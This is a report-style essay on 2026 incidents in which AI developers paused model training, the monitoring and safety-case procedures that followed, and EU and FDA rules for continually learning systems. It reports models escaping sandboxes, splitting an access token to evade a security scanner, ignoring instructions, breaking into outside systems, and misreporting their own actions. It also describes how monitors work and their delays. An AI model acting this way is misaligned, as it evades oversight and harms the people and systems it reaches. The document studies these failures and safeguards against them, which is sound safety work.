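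Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others needed an updated classifier.

The timing of the disclosure is a reason to treat company accounts with caution. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Outsiders learned about the paused environments only from the post of 31 August.

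### Pausing a model inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's first case of that year, in which problems arose during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry.

In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The exercise's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed those instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that let it do so. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran.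 It wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's release tests had not covered such behaviour, and safety checks that looked at one action at a time could miss the purpose of a whole sequence. The company paused internal access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
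- It built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But its examples of these include the model trying and failing to enter colleagues' computing sessions for no good reason, and a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. The replay also tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure OpenAI had used to build them, so it is weaker evidence of how well they catch new kinds. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

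Pausing the model could not undo its earlier actions. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

### The August pause

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, internal results suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for slowing down. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

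It is hard to tell which of the two developments mattered more. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The result for Astra had a formal consequence because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's August post does not identify who ordered the pause.

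During the pause, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring works in stages:

1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it writes.
2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.
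3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.
4. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

If both steps take the full time, the model could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. Most of this probably goes to the investigators, since probes need very little computation, but OpenAI doesn't give a breakdown in its post or explain how often it refits the classifiers during training.

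The largest run restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place by then, but the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Neither of these posts mentions discarding any training. OpenAI changed the training environment and then continued, whereas Anthropic had also gone back to earlier weights in February.

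### Another escape and a cancelled release

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training got past the new restrictions. It used a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited internet access, and queried a public chatbot. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

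OpenAI has since built a control system that, when instructed, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own. It makes stopping a model much faster, but someone still has to notice the problem and decide to use it.

In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for different reasons. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to going ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to keep the base model and give it further reinforcement learning, so it may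 not lose all the training behind the cancelled version.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model yet. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted an attack 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never had. OpenAI's post doesn't say how many tests were run, so readers can't tell what failure rate the result rules out. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that good results on staying within authorised limits may not carry over to the next version.

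InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training new models by six weeks, but says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Which signals led to the decisions

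| Decision | What prompted it | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn | Flattering answers | Behaviour in use |
| Mythos Preview rolled back | Notes to a reviewer, excessive caveats | Behaviour in training |
| Anthropic's environments frozen | Cheating, a review backlog, accidental training on reasoning | Behaviour in training, and faults in the software |
| Long-horizon model paused | Leaving the sandbox, evading a scanner | Behaviour in use, with some intentions stated in reasoning text |
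| OpenAI's August pause | The attack on Hugging Face, Astra's hacking ability | Behaviour in a test, and capability results |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unauthorised internet access | Behaviour in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | Misreported actions, acting without permission | Behaviour in tests |

None of the developers in these cases reports that activation readings led to its decision. OpenAI extended its activation classifiers to all this training only in August, and the companies may not describe every signal they used, so this doesn't show that such readings are useless. But it means the case for stopping a training run because of a probe's output still rests on experiments with much smaller models.

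The long-horizon model's reasoning text helped to explain its behaviour, since the model wrote down why it was splitting the token. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, The Next Web reports. If a model had evaded the scanner without mentioning it, developers would have had only its actions to judge by.

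Developers may rely more on activations in future decisions. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside assessors access to its models. One of them, Goodfire, will monitor training runs by analysing the models' internals.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI decided to pause in response to particular events, but on 28 September it proposed a standing requirement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will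 be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how the process should work:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
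3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

The automatic pause improves on the August procedure, under which people were expected to stop the activity themselves. To address several earlier mistakes, the guidelines also call for automated agents to find and repair environments that allow cheating, and for tamper-proof storage of transcripts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that graders should not see a model's reasoning, and that developers should track whether the model recognises tests and set thresholds at which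 such recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access for now. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find weaknesses first. The company was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

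Not everyone agrees that a safety case can support such a decision. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to continue, so they might approve dangerous models. Westover also objects that a rule which stops work only when danger is close may stop it too late, and proposes slowing development now. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member cited by The Next Web, favours giving a developer enough time to meet a safety standard over imposing a fixed delay.

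Westover is mainly concerned with safety cases for deploying a model, judged by outside auditors. OpenAI's version applies earlier, to whether training should continue, which partly addresses the objection about timing but not the one about evidence. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August because it believed its new requirements were sufficient, and the next month a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions. A dissenting report might have identified that gap, but only if its author had thought to look there.

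## Who may approve an update, and what the law says

OpenAI's safety reviews leave the final decision with people who work for the company that wants the training to continue. An approval is *independent* if the party proposing an update has no control over the evidence for it. The proposer therefore must not:

- choose the tests or the pass mark,
- read the hidden test questions,
- alter the record of results, including those of earlier attempts.

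The last condition matters because a proposer who could delete the records of 19 failed attempts could present a successful twentieth as the first attempt. The proposer may still supply the update, explain it and dispute the result.

### Three kinds of proposer

When a model proposes its own update, the independence of the approval depends partly on computer security. Zhang and Li kept their acceptance problems hidden from the model. A developer also has to keep the gate and the record where the model's code can't change them. Asking a second copy of the model to approve the update adds little independence, since the copy has the same weights and probably the same blind spots.

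A developer's safety team that can veto further training runs is more independent than the team doing the training. But both teams answer to the same executives and may lose money if the model is late.

The hardest case is a model that each customer trains separately. In a column for Mint, the lawyer Rahul Matthan imagines a law firm whose model learns from every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to a draft. The firm proposes an update each time it uses the model, perhaps without realising it. The developer has the tests and probes, but the firm can't send it confidential documents. The firm could send only the updated weights, but weights can retain pieces of the text they were trained on. If the developer ran its tests on the firm's computers, the firm might be able to read the tests. An outside tester who owed confidentiality to both sides might solve this, but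 would have to test each copy, because each firm's model will have learned something different.

### Human sign-off or automatic approval

Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-made model before anyone uses it. A person may notice a fault that no test covers, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Waiting for approval also gives slower tests time to finish, and a named approver can later explain the decision.

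The main objection to having a person review every update is that it is too slow. If 5,000 customers each have a copy that updates once a day, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each update, the reviews take 833 hours a day, which would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. Ten minutes is also too short to read the conversations from even one audit. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless updates in a row will probably start approving updates out of habit.

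Alternatively, people can agree on limits in advance and let software accept any update that stays within them. Software applies the limits the same way every time, but it checks only what its tests measure.

Reviewers can look for harm that the tests miss by closely examining a random sample of updates. If 1% of updates are harmful and reviewers examine 50 of the 5,000 made each day, they have about a 40% chance of sampling a harmful one on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. If they recognised the harm, they would soon learn that the limits were letting harmful updates through, but they would never see 99% of those updates. Reviewers' time therefore seems better spent on setting the limits, handling exceptions and checking a sample than on signing every update. An update that gives a model new powers, such as internet access, is a reasonable exception.

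### Changes determined in advance: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act already allows something similar for *high-risk* AI systems. These include some systems used in hiring, biometrics and the administration of justice, and some AI in products such as medical devices. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must first complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

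Article 43(4) of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, even if the system stays with the same user. Recital 128 describes this as either a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture, or a change in its intended purpose.

Paragraph 4 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose a provider documents that its system for ranking job applicants will retrain every month on the same kinds of data, and sets limits on its accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants. A monthly update within those limits should need no new assessment. If the system also started to judge video interviews, the exception probably wouldn't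 apply.

It is less clear how precisely a provider must describe the changes. Nobody can list the new value of every weight in advance, so the description has to cover the data, the procedure and the limits on the result. A provider whose model chooses its own training data would find even that difficult, and a description such as "the model will improve itself" specifies almost nothing. CERRE's policy paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Medical devices must also comply with EU device law, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, considers it unclear how the two sets of assessment rules apply to devices that keep learning.

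The exception also doesn't guarantee independent approval. Under Article 43, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. A provider can therefore propose the limits on future learning, choose the tests and judge the results. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, and the Commission can extend that requirement to other uses.

Two other provisions apply after release. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If an employer interviews only the applicants a system ranks highly, and the system learns only from those interviews, it may never receive evidence that it ranked someone else too low. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that such loops can also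 make a system's incoming data differ from its training data. A model that writes its own training texts has a feedback loop by design. But the provision concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover a model that gradually trains itself to be less honest.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

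Most of this does not yet apply in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, left the exception for learning systems unchanged but postponed the requirements that the assessments check. Those requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will have to meet them only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Someone will have to decide when the many small updates of a continually learning system add up to a significant change in design.

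### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Congress wrote this into law in 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's non-binding recommendations on what a plan should include. The 2024 edition, which it replaced, covers both updates that people make and those that software makes automatically.

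A plan has three parts. The right-hand column applies them to an invented program that looks for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on scans of adults:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retraining on scans from two named models of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks | A test on 500 scans with nodules, in which the 95% interval for the detection rate must lie above 90%, and a similar test for false alarms |
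| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Better detection on the new scanners, but possibly worse detection on old ones, so the test includes both |

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the program on scans from one of the named scanners. The new version finds the nodules in 470 of the 500 scans, or 94%, with a 95% interval from about 92% to 96%. If it also passes the false-alarm test, the update is within the plan and can go into use. If it had found them in only 460, the interval would have started at 89.6%, and the manufacturer would have had to keep the old version.

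Suppose the manufacturer wants the retrained program to read children's scans too. The plan covers only adults, so this change falls outside it, however well the program does on the 500 test scans. The manufacturer would need to apply again because the change could significantly affect safety. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the current guidance for deciding when a change needs a new application.

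The manufacturer still runs the tests, but it has to set the pass marks before it has any results, and an outside authority reviews those marks. The FDA also recommends test data that was not used to train the program, generally from sites that supplied no training data. This serves much the same purpose as SelfWrite's hidden problems.

Many devices reach the market because their manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. Otherwise, small declines could accumulate as each new device is compared with an already altered one.

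### What these rules do not reach

Both sets of rules work best when a system has a stated purpose and a test with known answers. A general-purpose language model has neither. The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and Article 43's procedure for approving planned changes applies to them only when they are part of a high-risk system. Regulators also use the computing power spent on training, or the number of parameters, as a rough measure of a model's capability. Matthan writes in Mint that a small model that kept learning could become much more capable while staying below their thresholds.

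The rules also don't list alignment among the properties to test. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective. An update could meet every limit on accuracy and still make a model more likely to deceive its users, as long as the deception didn't affect the tested task. Broader duties to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights might cover some of the resulting harm, but they don't require a provider to test for deception or power-seeking.

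These rules also don't require a developer to record activations or maintain probes. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can order a company to give it access to certain AI systems, including those the company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to explain how they work. This power may be broad enough to let an inspector attach hooks, though the regulation doesn't mention activations. An inspector would also need earlier checkpoints to see what had changed. The AI Office can order a company to keep its data, but that doesn't help if the company has already deleted those checkpoints.

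### Outside evaluators during training

Developers can give outsiders more access than the law requires. An *external evaluator* works for another organisation and usually tests a finished or nearly finished model. An *embedded evaluator* also comes from outside but follows the work from within the company, so it can examine checkpoints during training. OpenAI's agreement with four outside assessors moves toward this kind of access.

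The independence of such evaluators depends on the terms of their engagement. If the developer chooses them, pays them and decides which checkpoints they see, it still controls much of the evidence. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading had this weakness, since it relied partly on evidence that OpenAI did not share. Evaluators also need permission to publish unwelcome findings, and someone must be obliged to act on those findings. If evaluators can only advise, the developer is still approving its own training run. Evaluators should also withhold some of their probes and test questions from the training team, or these could become training targets.

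The European Union has created ways to keep AI providers from controlling the assessments they pay for. For high-risk systems within the AI Office's remit that need an outside assessment, the Commission will assign the work to approved bodies, which act on its behalf while the provider pays. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance, but neither arrangement provides for an evaluator to be present during every training run.

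A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise to give evaluators access. But if it offers commitments during an AI Office investigation, the Office can make them binding and impose daily penalties for breaking them. These commitments could include access for evaluators, but only where that would help ensure compliance with the Act.

### Liability for what a model learns later

When a model learns harmful behaviour after release, the developer, the customer who trained it and the people who approved the update may all blame one another. Writing in Mint, Matthan compares developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the household's meter. Under his proposal, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning. Once it had done so, the *deployer*, the organisation using the model, would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions it had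 taken. Matthan expects this to make deployers careful about what they teach their models.

Matthan's condition is harder to meet than the comparison suggests. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, even harmless fine-tuning greatly weakened a model's refusals, so the developer of such a model would still be liable under it. A developer also designs the procedure by which its model learns, whereas an electricity company doesn't decide how a household's wiring will change. A hospital using the model may be unable to inspect what its copy has learned. It would be fairer to hold deployers responsible for the data they choose, and developers for faults in the update procedure and the gate, though courts may struggle to tell which caused a particular harm.

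Liability under EU law can also extend past the point of sale. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

Responsibility for complying with the AI Act, unlike compensation, is a matter of who counts as the system's provider, and that can change. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. A hospital whose copy learned beyond the limits in the original documentation might therefore take on the provider's duties without noticing. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing. It can avoid these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system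 into a high-risk one.

Whoever is liable will need records. An article on the legal news site Mondaq suggests that insurers may want to know which version was running, what data it used and who approved the changes. If customers' copies learn separately, each copy needs its own history. The article also predicts disputes over missing logs and over alerts that a company saw but did not act on. A company might therefore decide it is safer not to monitor at all, but insurers could discourage this by charging more for unmonitored systems or refusing to cover them.
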